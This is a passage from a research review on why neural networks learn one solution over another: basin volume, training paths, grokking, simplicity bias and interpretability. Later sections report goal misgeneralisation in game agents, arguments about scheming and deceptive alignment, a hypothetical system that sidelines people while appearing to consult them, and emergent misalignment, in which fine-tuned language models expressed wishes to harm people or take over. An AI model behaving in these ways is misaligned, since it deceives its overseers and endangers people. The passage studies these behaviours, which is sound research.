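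Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that dataset size explained the conflict, since Yang's group had used much more data than Peleg and Hein. Pakman's group studied networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, so the possible settings can in principle be counted. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, which gives 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

Their counting method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at each step. It keeps an estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and favours moves to combinations with low estimates. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination. When the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts, and the algorithm repeats the process with smaller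 increases. The longest run took 645 hours.

Almost all the settings with no training errors had nearly the same test accuracy, so one chosen from them at random would almost certainly have about that accuracy. The table compares this figure with the average accuracy after gradient descent, in per cent, for the smallest network. Fashion-MNIST is the set of clothing photographs.

| Dataset and training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent, whole dataset at each step | Gradient descent, small batches |
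|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Gradient descent did better in every comparison, but its advantage generally shrank as the dataset grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Small batches were usually worse than using the whole dataset at each step, so the noise they add does not explain gradient descent's advantage here.

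The accuracy gap shrank partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as whole-dataset gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The largest training set was only 1% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, so the claim that the gap closes with enough data is an extrapolation. Mingard's results with 10,000 images are, however, compatible with it.

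Theorists have reasons to expect some agreement between SGD and sampling. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that if the noise in SGD's steps were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space, SGD would behave like a Bayesian sampler at a temperature set by that noise. It would then visit each minimum in proportion to its Bayesian evidence, a measure that combines fit with volume. Real gradient noise does not meet this condition. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, make weaker assumptions, but they describe a run that has already reached an optimum and is fluctuating around it, so their analysis does not explain why the run reached that optimum rather than another.

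### From a general solution to a memorised one

Under singular learning theory (SLT), a Bayesian learner can switch from a simpler solution to a more accurate one, so the order in which a network learns solutions offers another test. Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this switch in transformers that learned regression from examples in their input. They drew the hidden linear rules for training from a fixed list. The task was like the one Hoogland and colleagues used.

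Two strategies do well on this task. The general strategy, ridge regression, fits a line to the examples in the prompt, whatever rule produced them. The memorising strategy works out which rule on the list best fits the examples. Suppose the list contains only y = x and y = 3x, and the examples follow a new rule, y = 5x. Given enough examples, the general strategy will predict 5x and the memorising strategy will predict 3x. On rules from the list, the memorising strategy is more accurate, especially when the prompt contains few examples.

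When the list was intermediate in length, the transformers first approached the general strategy and later moved to the memorising one. SLT predicts this order if the general strategy has the higher loss but the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). Carroll and colleagues' LLC estimates supported that explanation.

Applying this prediction to training steps rather than examples requires a further hypothesis. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that SGD's preference at each step matches the Bayesian posterior for some number of examples, and that this number rises during training. They acknowledge that the weights SGD finds need not be the most probable ones.

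We would expect the same order if the training path chooses the solution. Deep linear networks also learn broad, strong patterns before weaker ones, and the finer distinctions between the listed rules are plausibly weaker patterns. Because the memorising strategy has the lower loss, any method that keeps reducing the loss should eventually reach it. Varying the size of the starting weights could separate the two explanations. This would not change either strategy's loss or LLC, so if the general stage became much longer or vanished, the path would have to be part of the explanation.

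### Two explanations of grokking

Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from memorised answers to a general rule. Because the training loss is already close to zero when the change happens, grokking is a better test of what determines which solution a network learns when several have nearly equal loss. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) argue that the network moves from a memorising basin with a high LLC to a generalising basin with a low one. Unlike Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, they do not treat training steps as a proxy for the number of examples. They use the LLC to identify which basin is statistically preferred, and attribute the timing of the move to the training dynamics.

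They studied addition modulo a prime p in a network with one layer of K hidden units, each of which squares its input. Every unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Multiplying the incoming weights by 2 and dividing the outgoing ones by 4 leaves the output unchanged, so each unit has 3p − 1 directions that matter. For a typical solution that uses all the units, this gives

generalising LLC = K(3p − 1)/2

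For the memorising solution, they assume that the incoming weights stay at their random values and that training changes only the outgoing weights. Each unit then contributes at most p directions, and the LLC lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

These formulas do not show that the generalising solution has the lower LLC. In the main experiment, p is 53 and K is 1,024, which gives a generalising LLC of 80,896 and a memorising LLC of at most 27,136. The generalising solution would have the lower LLC only if it used fewer than about a third of the hidden units. Cullen and colleagues allow for a solution with fewer effective units, and they describe their formula as a reference value that trained networks may fall below. The two figures also measure different things, because freezing the incoming weights leaves out directions in which the memorising network could vary.

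The measurements are more persuasive. Over 100 seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Training accuracy hardly changed, so the LLC revealed a change that training accuracy did not, even though it was computed from the training data alone. But the total curvature of the loss also peaked and fell during the same period, and the two measures diverged only after the network had generalised. A falling LLC is consistent with a pull towards solutions with large basin volumes, but it could also be a by-product of something else that changed the network.

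Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network moves from memorising to generalising because the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Like Nanda and colleagues, they argue that weight decay favours the generalising circuit over the memorising one.

Memorising more examples requires larger weights, whereas the general rule requires weights of the same size for any number of examples. Suppose each memorised example adds 1 unit of squared weight and the rule requires 2,000. Memorising then requires less squared weight than the rule only when there are fewer than 2,000 examples. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already grokked would return to memorising if its training continued on a small enough part of the data. They confirmed this and called it ungrokking. They also found that networks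 trained near the critical amount of data sometimes generalised only partly, as expected when the two solutions are about equally efficient.

Ungrokking is strong evidence that networks do not simply stay with the last solution they reached. It is weaker evidence for the efficiency account over the volume account. A memorising solution has fewer constraints to satisfy on a smaller dataset, so its LLC should fall too, which means both accounts can predict a critical dataset size. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or other regularisation. This fits the efficiency account more directly, because the LLC does not depend on the size of the weights.

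The two accounts would make different predictions if the solution with the smaller weights had the higher LLC. This is true of the loss (w − 1)² × (w + 2)⁴, where weight decay favours w = 1 but the LLC is lower at w = −2. A real task with two such solutions would show whether training favours smaller weights or a lower LLC. Most grokking experiments cannot show this, because the general rule probably has both.

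### Choosing training data to favour a solution

The evidence on grokking is mostly correlational, but *Patterning* reports an intervention. The experimenters used SLT to choose a change in the training data, predicted which solution it would favour, and then retrained the networks. They chose the change using susceptibilities. A susceptibility is how much a measured property of a network changes per small increase in the share of one kind of example in the training data.

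Estimating a susceptibility does not require retraining. The sampler that researchers use for the LLC visits many weight settings near the trained ones, and at each setting one records the property φ, the loss ℓ on the example and the average loss L on the training data. If the example became more common, settings that do well on it would become more probable, and the average of φ would shift towards its value at those settings. For a small change,

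susceptibility = −covariance of φ and (ℓ − L)

and the average of φ changes by nβ times the susceptibility times the increase in the example's share, where nβ is the weight that the sampler gives to the data.

Suppose half of the sampled settings have φ = 1 and an ℓ − L of 0.4, and the other half have φ = 3 and an ℓ − L of 0.2. The covariance is −0.1, so the susceptibility is 0.1. If nβ is 100, increasing the example's share by one percentage point should raise the average of φ from 2 to about 2.1.

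Susceptibilities can also be used to calculate how to reweight the data to produce a chosen change in a property. Suppose three kinds of example have susceptibilities of 2, 1 and 0 for a property, and the goal is to change it by 1. The smallest reweighting that achieves this is 0.4 for the first kind, 0.2 for the second and 0 for the third, which gives 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. For several properties at once, a matrix calculation called the pseudoinverse gives the smallest reweighting. It can also identify targets that no change in the available data would affect.

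One experiment targeted the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, in the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The experimenters used the susceptibilities of the model's 16 attention heads to identify the tokens most closely tied to this circuit. They then trained new models with the loss on those tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four, using four seeds for each setting. Giving the tokens zero weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them more weight than usual made the heads form sooner and more strongly, and models at the highest weight often had three induction heads, compared with one or two in ordinary models.

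This shows that susceptibilities can find the data on which a circuit depends. It is a poor test of whether volume or path chooses the solution, because under either view a network should fail to learn to continue repeated sequences if training doesn't reward it. Hitchcock and colleagues had a similar success with a transformer that learned to generate grids in which filled cells form a connected route from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that sparsely filled grids would make the route requirement easier to learn, and networks retrained on more of those grids did learn it faster. That result concerns learning speed and does not show a choice between solutions of equal loss.

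In the bracket task, the experimenters wanted to change the LLC of the counting solution or the nesting solution using only strings that both rules classify the same way. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and found two useful kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and their paths spend more steps below the starting height than above it. Both rules reject all of these strings.

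According to the susceptibilities, adding almost nested strings would raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so favour counting. Adding almost equal strings was meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution and so favour nesting. The experimenters trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten seeds and ten data orders. They scored each network on the ambiguous strings, such as ")(", from 0 if it always counts to 1 if it always checks nesting.

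| Training data | Mean score | Measured change in LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
| With more almost nested strings | 0.004 | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting |
| With more almost equal strings | 0.497 | Falls for both, most for nesting |

Both changes moved the networks in the predicted direction, and with the almost nested strings, all 100 learned to count. This is the best evidence that LLCs can guide a choice between rules that fit the data equally well. The almost equal strings worked by making nesting simpler, instead of making counting more complex as intended. *Patterning* suggests that the changes were too large for the theory, which describes small changes.

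The training path can also explain both results. An almost nested string looks correct until its last two brackets, so comparing the totals of opening and closing brackets may be the quickest way to learn to reject it. In an almost equal string the totals nearly match, but the running count of opening minus closing brackets stays below zero for a long time, so detecting that dip may help more. Extra strings of either kind change the slope of the loss at every step, and could strengthen one rule early in training whatever the final basin volumes are. *Patterning* treats the claim that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours as a hypothesis, and cites Mingard's comparison in support.

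Volume alone does not easily explain why some networks trained on the original data learned to count and others learned to check nesting. With a million training strings, an LLC difference of just 1 gives odds of a million to one, ignoring the smaller terms in the free energy. For 70% of runs to learn one rule and 30% the other, the LLCs would have to differ by only about 0.06, which is possible but would be a coincidence. More plausibly, each network settles into a rule early, while its fit is still rough and the odds are less extreme, and cannot easily switch afterwards. In that case, volume may influence which rule a network learns, but so does the stage of training at which it settles.

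### A sharper test

A small version of the bracket task would allow a direct comparison of volume shares and run shares. Of the 1,364 strings of even length with at most ten brackets, the counting and nesting rules disagree about 286. That leaves 1,078 for training, not many more than the 600 images in Pakman and colleagues' largest experiments. Their method could estimate how many weight settings classify all 1,078 correctly and how many of those settings follow each rule on the other 286.

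The experimenters would then train several thousand networks, drawing the starting weights from the same distribution they used to estimate the volumes. If 90% of the volume belonged to the counting rule but only 60% of the runs learned it, volume alone could not explain the result. If the shares matched, the experimenters would next change only the optimiser, the batch size or the order of the strings, keeping runs that reach the same training loss. These changes would not affect the volumes, so any shift in the share of runs that learn each rule would come from the training path.

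Longer training would show whether the networks had settled on a rule. If runs that had learned to count kept switching to the nesting rule until the share of runs using each rule matched its basin volume, the training path would determine only how long a network takes to reach the favoured solution. If those runs kept counting, the path would also determine which solution developers get.

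## Whether the simpler solution is the intended one

Basin volume and the training path can both lead a network to a simple solution. This usually helps on ordinary test data, because a short rule that fits many examples will rarely fail on new ones from the same source. On other inputs, it helps only if the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A network that looks only at colour gets most photographs right but fails on polar bears. A network that recognises shape, a more complex cue, gets those right too. If polar bears are rare in the training distribution, both networks will do well on a held-out test.

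### Networks that use only the simplest cue

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several cues could each determine the label on their own. They measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that cue allows. The simplest kind of cue needed one cut-off, because low values meant one class and high values the other. A more complex kind needed four, because the two classes alternated in five bands.

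One dataset had one simple cue and 49 complex cues, each with five bands. To find out which cues a trained network used, the team shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, so that it carried no information about the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the complex cues at once made almost no difference, even to the networks' confidence. A wide network still ignored the complex cues when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple cue used the complex cues to reach 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

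The team found the same pattern with images. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 0 always paired with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although one scored 95.4% when given only the vehicles.

This is surprising given the maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers. Suppose each of 50 cues puts an example at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A network that uses them all equally has a margin of about √50, or 7, and one that uses a single cue has a margin of 1. Yet training produced the solution with the smaller margin. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, on data with a simple cue, a three-band cue and noise. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the simple cue are far larger than those on the three-band cue, which have barely changed.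 The proof uses a loss that is zero for an example once the network classifies it with enough margin, so if training picks up one cue early, the weights on the others may change little.

Relying on simple cues can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while each complex cue was always right. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions. Tuning the step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem.

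These cues are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold more widely. To explain failures on real data, they must also assume that misleading cues tend to be simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that such studies used partly synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. It gives a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

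### An agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, training makes a system more likely to choose actions that lead to reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

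Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but appears to use them for another goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of ability, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent one can cause.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher shares reduced it further. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin missed it somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

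An agent that always ran right would lose at most 2% of the available reward on the mixed levels, so a small difference in reward was enough to change what most agents learned. CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so the agents could not memorise the exceptions as easily as a network can memorise one added bracket string.

A little variety was not enough in every game. In one maze, the experimenters placed the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. In another maze, an agent learned to go to a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials that counted. Colour may have been the simpler cue for this network, but the training reward did not indicate whether the agent was meant to follow colour or shape.

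Ease of learning can also differ from simplicity. In one game, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the experimenters made them plentiful, the agent sought out more keys than it could use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards. This explanation depends on how often training gives useful feedback, so it could hold even if "collect keys" were no simpler to describe than "open chests".

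Speaking of the agent's goal can even be misleading, because parts of an agent that were trained together can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. The CoinRun agents had two trained parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic gave high values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the experimenters made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, moving away from the positions the critic rated highest.

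### Predicting which goal an agent learns

Nobody had predicted that 2% would make such a difference, and there is still no theory for calculating the effect. Levine poses this as an open problem for mathematicians, with the game reduced to one dimension. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate perfect play, and the coin is placed randomly in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The task is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network moves right when it should move to the coin. The answer should depend on ε, the width of the network and how the game presents its inputs.

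For a policy that is linear in its inputs, Levine says, the way the inputs are encoded decides the outcome, and the starting weights do not. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the policy receives a constant cue of size b and a cue of size c that is positive when the coin is to the right and negative when it is to the left. It moves right when its output is positive. If the coin is always to the right, every training input is (b, c), and with the logistic loss the weights end up pointing in that direction. For a coin on the left, the input is (b, −c), and the output has the same sign as

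b² − c²

so the agent keeps going right if b is larger and turns back for the coin if c is larger.

If we add a few examples with the coin on the left, the maximum-margin solution ignores the constant cue, so with enough training the agent goes to the coin however small ε is. Langosco and colleagues, who trained nonlinear networks for a limited time, saw a more gradual improvement as they moved more coins. Levine reports that, under certain assumptions, standard infinite-width theories lead to the same result as the linear case. For finite-width networks, the problem is open for every ε, including zero, even with only two hidden units.

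### A simpler solution that fits slightly worse

In CoinRun's original levels, the training data did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a network can learn the wrong behaviour even when the data single out the right one. They imagine developers who provide a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that determine a unique ideal behaviour. A rule of thumb that complies in most cases could need far fewer effective weights than the ideal behaviour. In singular learning theory (SLT), a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler solution until there is enough data to outweigh its simplicity.

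If a shortcut rarely fails in training, it can take a very large amount of data before the intended solution has the lower free energy. Suppose the shortcut goes wrong in one training example in a million, and each mistake adds 5 to the loss on that example. Its average loss is then 0.000005 higher than that of the intended solution. If the shortcut's local learning coefficient (LLC) is lower by 1,000, it has the lower free energy until there are about 4.4 billion examples, including about 4,400 that it fails on. If it failed on 2% of examples, the intended solution would have the lower free energy after about 117,000. On this account, developers should worry most about situations that matter a great deal but hardly ever appear in training.

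Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that developers often compress a trained model to run it on a phone or a robot, which trades some accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

However, the mathematics does not imply that a simpler solution is misaligned. The formula contains only losses and LLCs, and the argument uses an example in which the simpler of two solutions is misaligned. It is just as easy to find examples in which the simpler solution is better. In Carroll and colleagues' transformers, the strategy with the lower estimated LLC was the one that also worked on new rules, and in modular addition the general rule is probably simpler than a list of memorised answers.

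In the bracket task, even which rule is simpler may depend on the network, because depth and weight decay affect whether networks tend to learn the counting rule or the nesting rule.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a reason to expect human values to be relatively complex. Following them may require a network to represent many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions, some of which a simplification would lose. This would make a simplified system less accurate, but not necessarily dangerous. For example, a system that dropped the exceptions to "do not help with weapons" might do nothing worse than refuse to help a museum curator.

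To support the stronger conclusion, they point to patterns in the world that would be dangerous for a powerful system to learn. One is that some subgoals are useful for almost any aim (instrumental convergence). A system might also learn from its data that human decisions are often worse than its own, and sideline people while appearing to consult them. These are hypotheses about what large networks will learn, and SLT does not imply them.

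The answer also depends on what the network learned beforehand. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already represent concepts such as honesty. Further training might then need only a small change to make the model act on them, even if they would take many bits to describe from scratch. The same is true of undesirable concepts, so pretraining could make the intended solution either more or less likely.

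### Counting the goals that fit

Another argument for expecting misaligned AI starts from the number of possible solutions. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. For AI, the space is the set of goals that a system could have and still do well in training, and developers intended only a small part of that set.

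Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, has applied this reasoning to scheming, a form of deceptive alignment in which the AI plans to gain power later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would serve all of them, whereas an AI that is not a schemer needs more specific motives. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a related 2024 argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that, because many generalisations fit the training data, the likelihood of deceptive alignment depends on the inductive biases of pretraining and safety training.

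In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the counting argument because the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit. The functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples far outnumber those that fit it and succeed. The seven-input networks of Mingard and colleagues are a clear counterexample to that conclusion, since they generalised well on simple targets even though nearly all the functions that fit their training data generalised badly. Belrose and Pope also object to treating all goals as equally likely when we don't know which one training will produce, because the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

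One respondent, who disagreed with other parts of the essay, accepted that assuming equal likelihood is a bad model of training. Another replied that overfitting is rare today only because researchers worked hard to find methods that prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The random-label experiments are partial evidence against this, because Inception generalised well even without the usual methods of discouraging overfitting. But Inception's architecture was the product of much research, and a plainer network did much worse.

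A better version of the argument would weight each solution by how likely training is to reach it. Suppose that probability falls as 2^(−length), as it did for random networks in the seven-input problem. Let the intended goal take a bits to specify. Let scheming take D extra bits, for the machinery that works out when to hide its aims, and let all the goals a schemer might have add up to a probability of one half. Then, leaving out whatever the two kinds of system share,

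odds of a schemer = ½ × 2^(a − D)

If a is 100 and D is 80, the odds are about 500,000 to 1 in favour of a schemer. If pretraining has reduced a to 30, the odds are about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1 against. The number of possible goals contributes only the factor of one half. The odds depend almost entirely on the difference between a and D, and nobody knows how to measure either in a real network.

Belrose and Pope also object that an AI may not have a basic inner goal separate from its behaviour. The actor and critic in CoinRun give this some support, since no single goal describes both. The CoinRun results are also evidence against both extremes in this dispute. The agents learned something closely tied to the coin in training, rather than the intended goal or an arbitrary one from the huge set that fitted the training data, and moving a few coins was usually enough to correct it. None of this is direct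 evidence about scheming, which would require an agent that could reason about its own training.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour in language models

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, its answers to unrelated questions sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. A copy trained on secure code did not give such answers.

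The training examples fit at least two rules, "behave badly when writing code" and "behave badly". The second needs no condition about the subject, so it may be simpler for a model that already represents bad behaviour in general. A toy model shows how bad behaviour could spread beyond code. Its strength is a + bd, where d is 1 for code and 0 for anything else. Fine-tuning on code alone requires only that a + b = 1, and gradient descent from a = b = 0 ends at a = b = 0.5. The model then behaves half as badly on every other subject as it does in code. Adding examples of good behaviour on other subjects would force a to zero.

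Turner, Soligo and colleagues argue in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* that the general solution is easier to learn. They compared solutions by their loss on the narrow dataset. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss.

The general solution's lower loss means that the data slightly favoured it, so the preference for it is not purely one between solutions with equal loss. Keeping a model's misbehaviour narrow is also an extra requirement, which could itself raise the loss. In a separate study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to reach other solutions. They found no strong runs in which the model behaved better in general at a similar or lower training loss. Such solutions may still exist,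 but the result suggests that ordinary training does not easily reach them.

The effect is less regular than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. For a larger test, Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model counted as showing the effect if its completions were significantly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

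GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed it with both random seeds. Three others showed it with only one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67.

The choice of narrow data seems to matter at least as much. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code but a misalignment rate of about 42% after medical fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Bad advice may be closer than flawed code to the model's representation of bad behaviour in general.

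Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed almost no broad misbehaviour, but the misbehaviour then increased sharply. In five of the seven runs that developed broad misbehaviour, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the narrow skill. If the general solution were easier in every sense, broad misbehaviour should have appeared at least as soon as the skill. The two findings can both be true if the general solution has the lower loss at the end of training but training reaches a narrower one first. Betley and colleagues had already compared the emergence of broad misbehaviour to grokking, in which a network fits its training data before it generalises.

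Stopping early may hide some of the problem, though. Schreiber and Goldstein treated a copy as safe if its misbehaviour was not statistically significant, so a copy that misbehaved slightly could still count as safe. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as one trained on secure code, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one.

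Other results depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the effect and reports that a few good examples made the model behave well again almost at once, but that most of this recovery depended on differences in response length. When the lengths were equalised, the model cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a model may score badly partly because it has lost general ability. It describes the reason for the broad generalisation as an open question.

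Attempts to prevent the effect can also replace one unintended rule with another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three methods that developers use. All three reduced the misbehaviour, but what remained appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless prompts, so a test without those contexts would have missed it.

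## Whether internal structure predicts behaviour on new kinds of input

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' case for studying learned algorithms depends on whether examining a network on familiar inputs makes it possible to predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones. Interpretability researchers have seldom tried to make such predictions. They usually test an explanation by altering the network and checking that its outputs change as expected, as Nanda and colleagues did with the addition network. An explanation can pass that test on familiar inputs and still be wrong about new ones.

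### How 270 networks treated ambiguous brackets

Li and colleagues used the bracket task to set up a testable prediction. They trained 270 small transformers, varying the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay (three settings). Every network correctly classified at least 99% of held-out strings like those in its training data. The team then gave each network 1,000 strings such as ")(", which a counting rule accepts but a nesting rule rejects.

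The answers showed three groups of networks. One group counted, another leaned towards nesting, and a third group of 18, which the task was not designed to produce, accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected all others. This first-symbol rule would be right on only 75% of the training strings, because it accepts every nested string but also half of those with unequal totals. The 18 networks scored at least 99% on the training strings, so they must have used another method on familiar strings.

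They scored about 55% on the ambiguous strings, as the first-symbol rule would. Among strings of twenty brackets with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, half begin with a closing bracket and one in eleven is nested. The rule rejects strings that begin with a closing bracket, which make up (1/2) ÷ (10/11), or 55%, of the non-nested strings.

All 18 networks had a single layer and no weight decay. Many other one-layer networks seemed to go through a first-symbol phase early in training before settling on counting. Li and colleagues hypothesise that the first-symbol rule survives in a leftover circuit, which weight decay would normally remove and which the network learned to suppress only on familiar strings. They did not isolate such a circuit. Whatever its cause, the behaviour makes forecasting difficult, because a correct account of how these networks classify training strings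 would not include the rule they follow on other strings.

Most of the networks with two or three layers seem to follow neither rule consistently, although Li and colleagues take the groups as support for the view that rule-following is all or nothing. No one-layer network learned nesting. Of the 180 deeper networks, 28 rejected at least 90% of the ambiguous strings, about 20 rejected fewer than 10%, and roughly 130 fell in between. Only three networks rejected every ambiguous string. For most of the deeper networks, we can therefore forecast only which rule the network will follow more often.

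### Attention heads that track nesting

The team next looked for a sign of nesting that is visible on familiar strings. Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they recorded how much attention each head gave from that marker to every earlier position. They called a position a violation if more closing than opening brackets had appeared by that point. A single violation makes a string fail the nesting rule, but a network that only compares totals does not need this information.

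A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations perfectly from its attention to all other positions. Li and colleagues counted a head as a tracking head if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. They found two types:

- Violation-detecting heads attend more to the violations.
- Sign-matching heads attend to the violations if the last bracket is one, and to the other positions if it is not.

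In "()))", the last two brackets are violations, and violation-detecting and sign-matching heads both attend to them. In ")(((", only the first bracket is a violation. A violation-detecting head attends to that bracket, while a sign-matching head attends to the other three. Among networks with a tracking head, 81% had only the sign-matching type and 9% had only the violation-detecting type.

No network had a tracking head in its first layer. This makes sense if the first layer has to compute the running balance at each position before a later layer can detect where it is negative. That would also help explain why one-layer networks never learned nesting.

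Tracking heads were a good sign of how a network would treat the ambiguous strings. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a tracking head rejected more than half of these strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no tracking head. This is not surprising, because *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* had already shown that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention.

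To test whether the heads add anything to what a developer already knows, the team compared them with two other predictors. One was a statistical model trained on five simple properties of a network's attention, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The other used only the network's depth, width and weight decay. The team scored each predictor by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen network from the nesting group above a randomly chosen network from outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

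| Information used | Tested on a random selection of networks | Tested on a combination of depth and weight decay left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking heads on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had already seen networks with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best forecast. Architecture was just as informative. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, and every one that the team trained leaned towards nesting. But when the predictor had not seen a combination of settings, the settings were almost useless, while the internal measures kept about two thirds of their advantage over guessing.

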